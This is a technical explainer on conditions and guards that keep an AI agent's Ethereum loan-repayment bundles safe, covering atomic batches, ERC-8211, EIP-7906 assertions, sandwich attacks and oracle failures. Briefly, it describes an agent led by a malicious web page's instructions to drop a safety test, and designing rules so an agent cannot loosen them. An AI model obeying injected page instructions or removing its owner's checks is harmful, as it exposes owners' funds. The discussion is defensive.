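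A frame can carry an atomic-batch flag, which ties it to the frame after it. A batch is an unbroken run of flagged frames plus the first unflagged frame that follows. If one frame in the batch fails, the node restores the state from just before the batch began and skips the remaining frames. For the loan plan, the first four steps need the flag and the repayment doesn't. The receipt after a failed sale would look like this:

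| Frame | Call | Flag | Status in the receipt | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Authorise the transaction and its fee | no | 1 (success) | Fee and sequence number |
| 1 | Withdraw | yes | 1 (success) | none |
| 2 | Approve the exchange | yes | 1 (success) | none |
| 3 | Sell | yes | 0 (failure) | none |
| 4 | Approve the lender | yes | 2 (skipped) | none |
| 5 | Repay | no | 2 (skipped) | none |

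An agent could easily misread this receipt. The withdrawal has status 1 although the node has undone it, because each frame that ran keeps its original status when the batch reverts. The receipt also has no status for the whole transaction. To find out whether the withdrawal took effect, the agent must check every frame in the same batch, or simply check how much collateral the lender holds.

A missing flag is a more serious mistake. If the agent omits the flag on the sale, the plan splits into two batches. The first ends with the sale, and the second contains the approval and the repayment. When the repayment fails, only the second batch reverts, which leaves the account with 2,492.5 USDC and a margin of 3.3 percent. Frames without flags don't protect each other, so the agent has to request atomicity explicitly. The sender's signature covers the flags, so anyone who relays the transaction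 can't remove them.

Each frame also has its own two gas limits, one for computation and one for new data the network must store, and unused gas does not carry over to the next frame. The agent has to set ten limits for the five loan calls instead of one, and the whole batch fails if any limit is too low. However, ordinary accounts could use batches without delegating to a contract, so a failed plan would leave no delegation behind. Buterin and colleagues expect smart accounts to become simpler and safer too, since their code would no longer have to process batches.

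Agents can't use any of this yet. In a call on 26 March 2026, developers decided against making frame transactions a main feature of Hegotá, an Ethereum upgrade that follows the Glamsterdam upgrade, according to the summary in *All Core Devs* (2026). The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 9* (2026) attributes the decision to a lack of agreement on implementation. The developers moved the proposal to "Considered for Inclusion", which the Foundation describes as a placeholder commitment to work on some proposal of this type.

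By September, *Hegotá*, a page on ethereum.org, listed the proposal as the second change scheduled for the upgrade. Developers planned a first test network, *frames-devnet-0*, for 24 September, partly to check that different versions of the node software produce the same frame receipts. In November, *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025), the official overview of the upgrade, still gave no activation date for the main network or the public test networks. *EIP-8141* was still a draft at the end of that month, so the details of the flag could change.

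### Why a builder bundle is weaker

Specialised firms called builders assemble blocks for most Ethereum validators, and an intermediary called a relay passes a finished block to the validator whose turn it is. A trader can send a builder several signed transactions and ask it to include all of them in a given order, or none.

Traders use builder bundles when they can't carry out a plan in a single transaction. In a sandwich trade, for example, a bot sees another trader's large order, buys the same token just before it, and sells just after the order pushes up the price. The other trader signs the middle transaction, so the bot can't combine all three trades into one transaction of its own. An ordinary account that can't make several calls in one transaction might also use a builder bundle. Wilson mentions wallets that can offer atomicity only through such arrangements with builders, and suggests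 that this may be enough for a trading platform.

However, no network rule ties the transactions in a builder bundle together. Each one is valid by itself, so a validator that obtains them can include some and leave out others. Sequence numbers offer a little protection because the network accepts an account's transactions only in order. Anyone who splits the bundle can therefore cut an account's plan short, but can't skip a step and include later ones. For the loan, stopping the plan early at any point leaves the margin at 3.3 percent.

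In April 2023, someone broke builder bundles apart. According to *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, evidence at the later trial showed that two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, placed transactions designed to attract sandwich bots. They then exploited a software flaw that revealed supposedly private transactions, and they substituted different ones. The block they published kept the bots' purchases but not the orders the bots had expected to trade around, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case*. This partial state left the bots with tokens they could no longer sell at a profit and cost the traders about 25 million dollars.

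The brothers' validator paid a penalty of about 1 ether, which is 2,500 dollars at the price in the loan example, or one ten-thousandth of the traders' loss. Wilson's definition of loose atomicity allows for failure only in a reorganisation, but these builder bundles failed because of what a validator chose to publish. The flaw was in MEV-Boost, the software through which most validators receive blocks from builders, so traders who had chosen an honest builder were also exposed.

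US prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024. Protos' *Code is Law* lists the charges as wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to receive stolen property. The jury could not agree after three days of deliberation, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). Prosecutors asked for a new trial as early as February 2026. Clarke instead acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026, and UA.News reports that her decision provides for the case to be closed.

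Clarke found that the prosecution had not proved a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. According to Steptoe's summary, she reasoned that the government had not shown that a validator's signature was a promise to publish a valid block. The signature might equally have been a commitment to propose the block or accept an economic penalty. This reasoning bears directly on how much protection a builder bundle offers. Protos quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

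The ruling is narrower than some of the headlines suggest. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes Clarke as saying the question was not whether the conduct was right or moral, or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not charged. Steptoe thinks binding terms or clearer exchange rules might have brought the case closer to those where courts find fraud. A builder that signs a contract with its customers may therefore owe them more than the intermediaries in this case owed the bots. But a lawsuit comes after the loss, and an agent's owner would first have to find out who separated the transactions.

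An agent can still use a builder for privacy. It puts the five loan calls into one atomic transaction and sends it directly to the builder instead of the public pool. If an intermediary leaks the transaction, other traders may trade against the planned sale, but they can't include the withdrawal without the repayment.

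## Writing the conditions that make a bundle revert

An atomic bundle reverts if one of its calls fails for a technical reason or if a condition someone wrote is false. A bad price doesn't cause a revert unless someone has set a minimum. Suppose the exchange in the loan plan is short of money that day and pays 1,500 USDC for the agent's 1 WETH, about 1,000 less than it should. The lender accepts the smaller repayment, all five calls succeed, and the loss becomes permanent. The debt falls to 4,300 USDC and the liquidation margin rises from 27.5 to 28.3 percent, so even a check on the loan's safety would pass.

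### Limits that the exchange enforces

Most exchange contracts accept an output floor. The agent sets a floor of 2,480 USDC in its order, and the exchange reverts if it would pay less. The expected return is 2,492.5 USDC, so this floor tolerates a shortfall of 0.5 percent. A much tighter floor can cost more than it saves, because it could cause a revert over a shortfall of 2 or 3 USDC, while the failed sale in the earlier example cost 8.75 USDC in fees.

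Many exchanges also accept a deadline, after which the sale reverts. Without one, a signed transaction could wait for days while WETH rises to 3,000 USDC. The sale could then go through at the old floor, 511 USDC below the market price.

The exchange checks only its own part of the plan, not what the account owes or which approvals remain open. Many other contracts offer no such limits. Whoever builds the bundle therefore has to add tests on the account's balances, debts and approvals. Each test is an extra call that reads a value and reverts if the value is outside its limit.

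A precondition runs before the actions and stops a plan based on outdated facts before the expensive calls have used much gas. A postcondition runs after the actions and tests the result, whichever contract caused it. Neither helps if the account's code ignores failed calls, as the careless loop did.

### Conditions for the loan plan

Five conditions describe the result the owner wants. For each, the last column of the table gives a case that would pass if that condition alone were missing.

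| Condition | Failure it catches | What passes without it |
|---|---|---|
| The sale returns at least 2,480 USDC | A poor price | The owner repays 500 USDC by hand after the agent signs. The sale brings in only 2,000, but the debt still ends at 3,300. |
| The final debt is at most 3,320 USDC | A repayment that is too small | The agent repays 1,600 USDC and leaves the rest unused. The debt is 4,200 and the margin 30 percent. |
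| The liquidation margin is no lower than before | A loss of collateral | After the repayment, a second withdrawal sends 1 WETH to a wrong address. The margin is 17.3 percent. |
| The exchange and the lender have no approvals left | An open permission | The agent approves an unlimited amount, and the exchange can take WETH from the account later. |
| No other balance is lower than before | Money taken from elsewhere in the account | The exchange pays the proceeds to a wrong address, and the repayment uses 2,492.5 USDC that the owner had set aside. |

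The debt limit is the starting debt of 5,800 minus the output floor. "Other balances" means everything except the collateral and the debt, which the plan changes on purpose. The owner wants the other balances unchanged, but the test should only forbid a decrease. If it required the exact balances recorded at signing, a stranger could block the plan by sending the account a tiny amount of USDC.

These five conditions don't catch a repeated plan, in which the agent loses the confirmation and sells a second WETH. The second run ends with a debt of 815 USDC and a margin of 79.6 percent, so it passes every condition. A precondition that the debt must be at least 5,800 USDC makes the second run revert. Interest only increases the debt, so waiting doesn't make the precondition fail.

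The margin condition is also loose. The plan should raise the margin to 44.9 percent, so a mistaken withdrawal could lose another 0.7 WETH, worth 1,750 USDC, and still meet the condition with a margin of 28.1 percent. Requiring the lender to hold at least 3 WETH at the end prevents this loss and, unlike a higher margin requirement, doesn't depend on a price.

With the new precondition in place, the output floor is logically redundant. If the debt falls from at least 5,800 to at most 3,320 and no other balance falls, the sale must have brought in at least 2,480. The floor is still worth keeping because it stops a bad sale before the later calls run, and it works even if one of the other tests is wrong.

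### Amounts that the agent can't know in advance

An ordinary batch fixes every number when the agent signs, before the agent knows what the sale will return. If the agent sets the repayment at 2,492.5 USDC and the sale returns 2,485, the repayment fails for lack of funds and the bundle reverts, even though the owner would have accepted that price. Setting the repayment at 2,480 leaves the debt slightly above the 3,320 limit, because interest at an assumed 5 percent a year adds about 0.79 USDC a day.

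ERC-8211, a draft standard from February 2026, lets a smart account look up amounts during execution. *Smart Batching* (Javor, Dujmušić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a batch that swaps 100 USDC for WETH and supplies the WETH to a lender. The agent has guessed 0.05 WETH for the second step, but the swap returns 0.0495, so the second step fails and the whole batch reverts. Under ERC-8211, the second step instead has the account read its WETH balance and supply 0.0495.

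For each value, the batch specifies how to obtain it: as a number written at signing, as a balance, or as the answer to a read-only call to any contract. It also specifies whether the value is the address to call, the amount of ether to send or part of the call's input. The agent can attach constraints to the value:

- EQ: the value equals a given number.
- GTE: the value is at least a given number.
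- LTE: the value is at most a given number.
- IN: the value lies between two given numbers, or equals one of them.

The account processes the entries in order. It fetches an entry's values, tests their constraints, assembles the call and makes it. A failure at any point reverts the whole batch. If an entry has no address to call, the account skips the call but still fetches and tests the values, which makes the entry a pure test. The loan plan could look like this:

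```
test   debt                      GTE 5,800
call   withdraw                  1 WETH
call   approve the exchange      1 WETH
call   sell                      1 WETH, floor 2,480, save the result
call   approve the lender        saved result
call   repay                     saved result
test   debt                      LTE 3,320
test   collateral                GTE 3 WETH
test   health factor             GTE 1.38
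test   exchange's permission     EQ 0
test   lender's permission       EQ 0
test   USDC and WETH balances    GTE the balances at signing
```

Javor and colleagues recommend reading a balance instead of saving a call's result, because it uses less gas and is simpler to write. Reading the balance would be a mistake for an account that also holds 3,000 USDC in reserve. The lender would receive the whole balance of 5,492.5 USDC, including the reserve, and the debt would drop to 307.5. Of the tests above, only the one on the USDC balance would catch this.

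The limits in the published examples are also poor models. The proposal's forum thread, *ERC-8211*, includes a test between the swap and the deposit that requires a balance of at least 0.04 WETH. This is 20 percent below the guess of 0.05, so a very bad swap would pass. The draft's version of the example requires only that the amount be at least 1 in the token's smallest unit, which rules out only zero. But elsewhere the draft advises users to set meaningful minimums.

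Constraints compare a value with numbers that the agent wrote at signing. They can't directly compare it with something the batch read earlier, which is why "no lower than before" became a health factor of 1.38 in the loan plan. A software kit from Biconomy, a company that helped develop the standard, gets this wrong in an example that transfers 50 USDC. According to a comment in the code, the recipient's balance must have increased by at least that amount. The test only requires the recipient to hold 50 USDC at the end, so a recipient who already had 50 would pass even if nothing arrived. To test the increase, the agent would have to add 50 to the recipient's balance at signing and require that total, or use a helper contract that records the balance before the transfer.

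The draft's execution rules also omit two checks from the corrected loop shown earlier. The account reverts if a call fails, but it does not check that the address has code or that a token transfer returned "true". If the agent leaves out an address by mistake, the account treats the action as a pure test. In all of these cases, the step does nothing and the batch continues, so the tests at the end are the only protection.

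### Objections to ERC-8211

One forum reader asked why the account shouldn't run an interpreter, a program that could carry out any logic the user wanted. One of the proposal's authors replied that this would make it almost impossible for wallets to predict what a transaction does, whereas a small fixed set of operations lets them show its effects to the user.

Biconomy makes a similar argument about Weiroll, a 2021 system that passes the result of one call to the next. Weiroll's encoding is more compact, which makes simple chains of calls cheaper. But it has no built-in conditions, so developers have to deploy separate contracts to test results. Biconomy is comparing its own product with a rival, but its comparison is more credible because it admits that Weiroll is cheaper for simple chains.

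A reviewer in the thread pointed out that the constraints treat every value as a number that can't be negative. Ethereum contracts store −1 with the same bits as the largest possible non-negative number, so −1 would pass a test for "at least 0". This doesn't affect the loan plan, because debts and balances are never negative, but it would break a test on a profit or a price change.

The reviewer also pointed out that all constraints must hold at once. A user who wants to sell if the price falls below one level or rises above another would need a helper contract, which the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

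The authors agreed with both points and said they had run into these limits in practice. Biconomy's *ERC-8211 Reference Implementation* describes signed comparisons and an OR constraint as unaudited additions. According to Biconomy's *ERC-8211 Smart Batching*, both have since been released with a May 2026 audit by Pashov Audit Group. Accounts on older versions don't have them, so an agent has to check the account's version before relying on either. An OR constraint can't contain another OR constraint.

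A third limitation, which the authors left in place, is that a batch can save only results of a fixed size. If a function returns a list, the first part of the result is usually the number 32, which marks where the list begins. If an exchange returned a list of amounts, the loan plan would therefore save 32 and repay 0.000032 USDC, and the test on the debt would then revert the bundle. The authors chose this restriction to keep transactions readable. They suggest using a "lens", a read-only contract that picks the required item out of a longer result.

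Biconomy also claims that the user pays no gas if a condition fails. On Ethereum, somebody always pays gas for a transaction that reverts, so the claim can be true only if a simulation catches the failure before anyone sends the transaction or a sponsor pays the fee.

### Rules that the agent can't remove

All the tests above are entries in the bundle, so an agent that builds the bundle can leave one out, either by mistake or because instructions on a malicious web page led it to. The account can prevent this by enforcing its own rules.

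Safe, a widely used smart account, lets its owners install a guard, which is a contract that the account calls before and after each transaction and that can make the transaction revert. A guard could record the health factor beforehand and compare it afterwards, which enforces a true "no lower than before" condition. The agent can't remove the guard unless it also has the authority to change the account's settings. But Safe accounts also accept modules, add-ons that can act for the account without the usual signatures, and in older versions the guard does not check what a module does. An owner who gives an agent access through a module has to make sure that the guard covers that module. A faulty guard can also lock the owner out by rejecting every transaction.

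Guards can restrict actions as well as results. A contributor to the forum thread *EIP-7906* wrote such a guard for Safe after the theft of about $1.5 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit in February 2025. The people who controlled a Safe account had unknowingly approved a transaction that ran the attackers' code as the account's own. The guard lets an account run a contract's code as its own only if the owner has listed that contract in advance. Safe runs batches the same way, so the list has to include its batching contract.

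MetaMask's delegation framework attaches the rules to the agent's permission instead of to the account. The owner signs a message, separate from an EIP-7702 delegation, that lets the agent act for the account under certain rules. Each rule is a contract with hooks, functions that run before and after the agent's action. One hook can record the USDC balance, and a later one can revert if the balance has fallen. The owner can give two agents different rules. The rules don't apply when the owner acts directly, so they offer no protection if the agent obtains the owner's key.

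With either method, the final check has to run after the whole bundle. If it ran after each call, the loan plan could never succeed, because the withdrawal alone cuts the margin to 3.3 percent.

### Checking that nothing else changed

A guard can test only the values its author thought to include. For the loan, it can confirm that the exchange and the lender have no approvals left. But an extra call in the bundle might have approved a third address, and a token contract can report the permission of a particular address but can't list every address that has permission. Alex Forshtat, who co-wrote the proposal under discussion, gave this as a reason accounts can't enforce a rule that allows certain effects and forbids all others.

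*EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) would make such a rule possible by changing Ethereum. The draft adds an assertion frame to the frame transactions of Buterin and colleagues. This frame runs after all the actions, and its code can read the event logs and a list of the transaction's net changes, including changes to ether balances, the values that contracts store, account code and sequence numbers. Tokens keep balances and permissions as stored values, so the list would include the approval of a third address. The frame can't change anything. If it fails, the node undoes all the actions, even if they belonged to different atomic batches, but the fee is still paid.

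The draft does not require a transaction to include an assertion, so the account's own authorisation code has to check for the right one and reject any transaction without it. The assertion contract must also be non-upgradeable, since a malicious bundle could otherwise replace it before the test ran.

A strict rule against other changes would block some legitimate trades. Trading services often choose a route through several exchanges at the last moment, so a transaction can change different stored values from those the user saw change in a simulation. One contributor therefore preferred to test event logs, which describe results such as "this account transferred 1 WETH". *EIP-draft*, a separate proposal, would have the user sign a declaration of the events that a transaction may produce. Forshtat answered that a contract can change its state without logging an event, or log an event when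 nothing has changed. He suggested that rules for the 100 or so most popular tokens and applications would be fairly easy to write and already very useful. That seems right for the loan plan, where an assertion could forbid unexpected changes to the owner's tokens and permissions and ignore changes to the exchange's own records.

Later in the thread, a reviewer asked why a test at the end of an ordinary atomic batch wouldn't be enough. Forshtat replied that it would protect only that batch, and that its "before" value could be one the user never saw. For example, a value might be 0 when the user signs, then rise to 1 in one batch and 2 in the next. An assertion limited to the second batch would compare 2 with 1, rather than with the 0 from when the user signed.

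The power to undo everything creates a problem for sponsors who pay the network fee in ether and receive tokens from the user in return. A failed assertion undoes the user's payment, because that payment is one of the actions, but the sponsor's fee remains spent. A user could drain the sponsor at no cost by adding an assertion designed to fail. An opponent of special treatment for sponsors argued that nobody would gain from this. The contributor who had raised the problem replied that an attacker might only want to do damage. Forshtat answered that sponsors should collect the tokens before they agree to pay, in a part of the transaction that assertions can't undo. The contributor objected that Ethereum's public pool would reject such transactions, so they would have to use a separate network of nodes.

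Even a complete assertion covers only the transaction that contains it. If an earlier plan gave an exchange permission to take tokens, the exchange can still use that permission in a separate transaction.

### Who should write the conditions

An agent that writes both the plan and its tests can make the same mistake in both. Suppose the agent uses a wrong price of 1,500 USDC for WETH. It expects the sale to return 1,495.5 USDC, sets the floor at 1,488, and calculates a debt limit of 4,312 from that floor. The bad sale from the beginning of this section returns 1,500 USDC and leaves a debt of 4,300, so it passes both tests. It also passes the margin test, at 28.3 percent. The conditions are consistent with each other, but they don't stop the sale because they all depend on the same wrong price.

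A test can also pass because it uses a value from the wrong place. If the agent reads the debt from a lender where the account never borrowed, the result is 0, which satisfies "at most 3,320". A range of 3,000 to 3,320 would catch this, as would the precondition that the debt start at 5,800 or more.

Applications could supply the rules, and one contributor to the EIP-7906 thread argued that application developers know best what should happen. The contributor also warned that a malicious application could supply rules that allow too much, and that an honest one could overlook unusual cases. An exchange also has no information about the owner's loan. Forshtat expected wallets to provide standard rules for well-known contracts. Users could then tighten those rules, for example by forbidding transfers of an especially valuable asset. Another contributor has built a demonstration on a test network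 and proposes shared assertion contracts for each token standard, so that agents would not need to write their own.

For the loan, the owner can set the lasting rules once, in a guard or in the agent's permission. These rules require that a bundle leave no approvals behind, lower no other balance and lose no margin. The output floor and the debt limit change with each plan, so a separate program should calculate them. It should be ordinary code with its own source of prices, because a second language model that reads the agent's notes could easily accept the agent's wrong price. The account can require the program's signature on every bundle, so that the agent can add stricter tests but can't loosen the existing ones.

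Forshtat and colleagues warn that people should treat an incomplete assertion as no better than none, because it creates a false sense of security. This is too strong for the loan plan, where each condition in the table catches a real loss even if another is missing. But the warning applies to an owner who stops reviewing the agent's plans after seeing a few tests pass. These tests would all pass, for instance, even if the owner had meant a different loan.

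## When a condition depends on prices, timing or facts outside the bundle

A condition can work as written and still let a bad trade through if the value it tests is wrong. A completed bundle guarantees only that each condition was true of the value the bundle read, when it read it. That value could still have been incorrect, out of date or manipulated.

Let s be the state of the blockchain when a test runs, r(s) the value that the test reads from that state, and c the condition. A completed bundle guarantees that

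c(r(s)) is true

whereas the owner usually wants c(v) to be true, where v is the real price or the real event.

For most of the tests in the loan plan, the two are the same. The account owes the 3,307.5 USDC that the lender's contract records, and the exchange has no permission if the token contract records none. The health factor is different because the lender calculates it from a price reported by an oracle, a service that writes outside data, usually prices, onto a blockchain. If the oracle's price for WETH were twice the real one, a dangerous loan could pass the test. The limits of at least 3 WETH of collateral and at most 3,320 USDC of debt would still work, since neither depends on a price. But the owner can't avoid prices altogether, because someone needs a price to choose the output floor.

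### Between the simulation and the block

Before sending a bundle, an agent can simulate it on a copy of recent state to see what the bundle would do. But other transactions may change the state before the signed bundle runs. If the agent takes a minute to consider the result, its plan is about five blocks old when it signs.

*WalletProbe* (Hu, He and Wang, 2025) tested 39 browser extensions that hold people's keys or check their transactions. Ten of them run simulations, and all ten could show a result that another transaction earlier in the same block would make false. Hu and colleagues call this an inherent limitation, because a simulator can't account for a transaction that isn't in its data.

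Some contracts also detect a simulation and behave differently in it. Two wallets, MetaMask and Rabby, set the gas price to zero in their simulations, but a real Ethereum transaction would have a nonzero gas price. A malicious contract can therefore pay the user when the gas price is zero and take the user's money otherwise. Hu and colleagues found 26 contracts from 2024 that used values like this to determine which calls or transfers to make. After the researchers reported the problem, both wallets stopped showing simulation results for transactions that depend on such values.

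In January 2025, attackers exploited the delay between simulation and signing. *Transaction Simulation Spoofing*, a report by Scam Sniffer, which makes a security extension, describes a phishing site that invited the victim to claim some ether. The victim's wallet simulated the claim and showed a tiny incoming payment. The attackers then changed their contract's state, and the victim signed about 30 seconds later. The transaction emptied the wallet of 143.45 ether, worth about $460,895.

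This method was probably rare at the time. CryptoSlate's *Crypto phishing scams drained $10.25 million in January* reports $471,000 in losses from it that month, so this theft accounts for nearly all of them. However, that total also comes from Scam Sniffer, so it doesn't independently confirm the theft.

Scam Sniffer recommends that wallets repeat the simulation before critical operations and show which block it used. A repeat just before the signature would probably have exposed this theft, because the attackers had already changed the contract, but it would not expose a change made after the signature. A test inside the transaction can catch a change made at either time, since it runs on the same state as the actions. A bundle containing this claim would have reverted if it had applied to ether the loan plan's rule that no other balance may fall. Simulation can still reveal a wrong address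 or a missing approval before the owner pays a fee.

### Who can change the value while the bundle waits

A precondition that is true in the simulation may be false by the time the bundle runs. Whether this can happen depends on who can change the values the precondition reads. *On Identifying Sound Conditions for Frontrunning Resistance* (Holler, Dübler and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for front-running, in which someone sees a pending transaction and gets another one executed before it.

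One of their examples is a contract that sells tokens for a fee, which the contract's owner can raise. A buyer might check the fee and send an order, but the owner could see the order and raise the fee before it goes through. If the contract makes the owner announce each change k blocks in advance, and the network always includes an order within k blocks, the buyer is safe as long as no change already announced can take effect during that time.

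Holler and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm. It starts from the result the user wants and lists the stored values the result depends on. It then adds a requirement that nobody else can change those values while the order waits. That requirement may depend on further stored values, so the algorithm repeats the step until outsiders can no longer make the condition false, though sometimes it finds no safe condition. The current price on an exchange is a hard case, since anyone can change it by trading. An output floor makes the bundle revert if the price is too bad, but it doesn't make the price predictable.

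Ethereum doesn't promise to include a transaction within a fixed number of blocks. A deadline partly makes up for this.

Front-running can do harm even when it brings the attacker no immediate financial gain. Holler and colleagues counted 393 front-running flaws in 287 published audits of smart contracts, and 55 percent of them offered no such gain. Some of these only let an attacker block another user.

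The loan plan has a flaw of this kind. Its precondition requires a debt of at least 5,800 USDC, and lenders such as Aave let anyone repay part of another account's debt. A stranger could repay 1 USDC just before the bundle runs, and the bundle would revert at the owner's expense. A limit of 5,000 would be safer because a stranger would have to give away 800 USDC to block the plan. A repeated plan would still revert, since it would start from a debt of 3,307.5. With the lower limit, however, the output floor is no longer redundant and must be kept.

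### How a manipulated pool defeats a floor

Many exchanges on Ethereum are pools. In the simplest type, a contract holds two tokens and keeps the product of their amounts constant. If a pool holds x WETH and y USDC, someone who sells d WETH receives

y × d / (x + d)

In a pool of 1,000 WETH and 2,500,000 USDC with no fees, an owner who sells 10 WETH receives 2,500,000 × 10 / 1,010, or 24,752 USDC. If the agent sets a floor 1 percent below this quote, at 24,505 USDC, the owner can lose at most about 248 USDC against it.

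Now suppose the bundle asks the pool for a quote during execution and sets the floor 1 percent below that. An attacker sells 250 WETH just before the bundle runs and buys it back just afterwards:

| Step | WETH in the pool | USDC in the pool | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 2,500,000 | none |
| Attacker sells 250 WETH | 1,250 | 2,000,000 | Attacker receives 500,000 USDC |
| Bundle sells 10 WETH | 1,260 | 1,984,127 | Owner receives 15,873 USDC |
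| Attacker buys 250 WETH | 1,010 | 2,475,248 | Attacker pays 491,121 USDC |

The bundle's quote is 15,873 USDC and its floor is 15,714, so the sale passes. The owner receives about 36 percent less than the honest quote, and the attacker profits by the difference, 8,879 USDC. If the pool charged a 0.3 percent fee on each trade, the attacker would still make about 5,900 USDC.

A floor that the bundle reads from the pool gives no protection, because the attacker lowers the floor and the price together. Atomicity doesn't help either, because the attacker's two trades run before and after the bundle. This is a sandwich trade, like the ones the bots in the Peraire-Bueno case were attempting.

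With the floor fixed at 24,505, the attacker can sell only about 5 WETH first, because a larger sale would make the bundle revert. The floor limits the loss but doesn't prevent the attack. The attacker can still take nearly all of the 248 USDC that the owner was willing to lose, minus the attacker's own fees.

*How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximate formula for these attacks, in which the attacker's best first trade is half the size of the victim's, or less if the victim's floor requires it. In the exact calculation for this pool, ignoring fees, the attacker's profit instead keeps growing with the size of the first trade, so only the floor limits that trade.

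Exchange fees make small sales unattractive to attack. A small first trade by the attacker lowers the victim's proceeds by about twice the trade's share of the pool, and the attacker pays the fee on two trades. The attack covers those fees only if the victim's sale is larger than the fee rate times the pool's WETH, or 0.003 × 1,000 = 3 WETH. The loan plan's sale of 1 WETH would be too small to attack in this pool, but large enough in a pool a tenth of the size.

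A much larger loss occurred in March 2025. According to Gogol and colleagues, a trader tried to swap 220,000 USDC for USDT, another token meant to stay at one dollar, but a sandwich trade left them with only about 5,000 USDT. Even a loose fixed floor of 200,000 USDT would have made the swap revert.

### Oracle delays

A price from an oracle is harder to manipulate with a single trade, but it can be out of date. Each update costs gas, so many oracles write a new price only when the price has moved by a set amount (the deviation threshold) or the maximum time between updates has passed (the heartbeat), as Chaos Labs' *Push Price Oracles* explains.

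Chainlink's *ETH / USD* page lists a deviation threshold of 0.5 percent for a widely used ether price feed on Ethereum. Pyth Network, another supplier, gives a default threshold of 1 percent and a heartbeat of one hour for the feeds it sponsors on the Berachain blockchain. Settings vary between blockchains and can change. Chainlink's *Lower Heartbeat and Deviation Thresholds on Select Arbitrum Data Feeds* (2026), for example, announced lower values for nine feeds on the Arbitrum network, including ether's. An agent that works on several networks should look up the settings for each feed it uses.

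The feed's update threshold of 0.5 percent matters for the loan plan because it is as large as the shortfall the output floor allows. Suppose the program that sets the floor reads a price of 2,500 dollars from the feed. The market price could be anywhere between about 2,487.5 and 2,512.5 dollars without triggering an update. At 2,487.5, the sale returns 2,480 USDC after the exchange's fee, which is right at the floor, so any further fall causes a revert. At 2,512.5, a fair sale returns 2,505 USDC, so the same floor permits a loss of 25 USDC, twice what the owner intended. In a fast market the feed's error can be larger, because the update is a transaction that has to wait for a block.

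A bundle can revert if the oracle's price is older than a set limit. The limit has to be longer than the feed's heartbeat, which is the maximum time between scheduled updates. With a heartbeat of one hour, a ten-minute limit would often reject a working feed when the market is quiet. A limit slightly over an hour accepts a working feed but detects little except a feed that has stopped.

### Oracle errors

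A recent price can also be completely wrong. In November 2025, a Chainlink oracle reported that one wrsETH, a token whose value derives from ether, was worth about 1.65 million ether. Within 30 seconds, an attacker used this price to borrow large sums from Moonwell, a lender on the Base network, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. Moonwell was left with almost $3.7 million of bad debt (loans no longer covered by their collateral). The price would have passed a freshness check because it was seconds old.

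Moonwell had a second failure on 15 February 2026, this time because of its own configuration. Its system was supposed to price cbETH, Coinbase's token for staked ether, by multiplying the token's value in ether by the dollar price of ether. Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026) reports that the new configuration left out the multiplication. Moonwell therefore valued cbETH at about $1.12 when its market price was around $2,200. Liquidators could repay roughly a dollar of debt and take a whole cbETH, which left Moonwell with about $1.78 million of bad debt.

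An AI tool had helped write the faulty code. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that a security auditor first attributed the flaw to the model Claude Opus 4.6. The auditor later conceded that senior developers could have made the same mistake, but criticised Moonwell for not testing rigorously enough to catch it.

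An error of less than 3 percent caused more liquidations at Aave on 10 March 2026. The token involved, wstETH, represents staked ether and slowly gains value against ether as rewards accumulate. Aave caps this exchange rate at a past rate plus an allowance for growth since then, to stop anyone from inflating the price.

According to *Post-Mortem*, a report by Chaos Labs, whose software calculated the update, the software tried to set the stored rate to 1.2282, the exchange rate from seven days earlier. Aave's contract allowed an increase of only 3 percent every three days, so the stored rate rose from 1.1572 to only 1.1919. But the contract still accepted the date from seven days earlier. Adding seven days of growth to the lower figure gave a limit of about 1.1939, roughly 2.85 percent below the real exchange rate, and Aave used this limit as the rate.

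The lower rate exposed accounts whose health factor was below 1.0288. Liquidators sold off positions in 34 accounts, involving 10,938 wstETH worth about $26 million. Liquidation bonuses and the artificially low price yielded about 499 ether, including some fees paid to Aave. Aave recovered part of this and planned to compensate the borrowers.

*Post-Mortem*, by LlamaRisk, another firm that monitors risk for Aave, adds that a newly deployed automated agent had pushed the update, and calls for better testing and oversight of such systems. It attributes the problem to the configuration rather than any flaw in the underlying design. That seems too generous, because the design allowed one update to combine a restricted rate with an unrestricted date. A simple check that the new limit was above the current exchange rate would have stopped the update.

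Users also have to trust whoever controls the feed. Ackee, a security firm, found in an undated review that Chainlink could replace the code behind its feeds. Nine key holders controlled the feeds Ackee examined, and any four of them could change a feed arbitrarily.

### Payments and deliveries outside the blockchain

A contract can't directly check a bank account or the contents of a parcel, only an attestation, which is a signed statement that something has happened.

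Suppose an agent sells 2,000 USDC to a buyer who will pay in dollars by bank transfer. The bundle releases the USDC only if it contains a signed statement from a payment company that the dollars have arrived. The contract can check that the company's key signed the statement and that the statement names this order and the right amount. It should also reject statements that have expired or already been used. Otherwise, the buyer could present the same statement twice and collect 4,000 USDC for one payment.

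These checks establish only what the company signed. If the company made a mistake or lied, or a thief stole its key, the bundle releases the USDC anyway. A true statement can also become false later. Banks can reverse some payments after they arrive, but the owner can't reverse the USDC transfer. For deliveries, a courier can attest that a parcel reached an address, but usually doesn't know whether it contained the right goods.

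The agent should not hold the key that signs the attestation. If it does, the condition only checks the agent's own conclusion that the payment arrived, which could rest on a forged email.

An owner can require statements from two of three companies, so one stolen key is not enough. This costs more and takes longer, and it helps only if the companies check the payment independently. If all three rely on the same bank record, an error in that record will mislead all of them. The contract can also hold the USDC for several days in case the bank reverses the payment. The buyer then has to wait, someone has to settle disputes, and the final release happens in a later transaction, outside the bundle.

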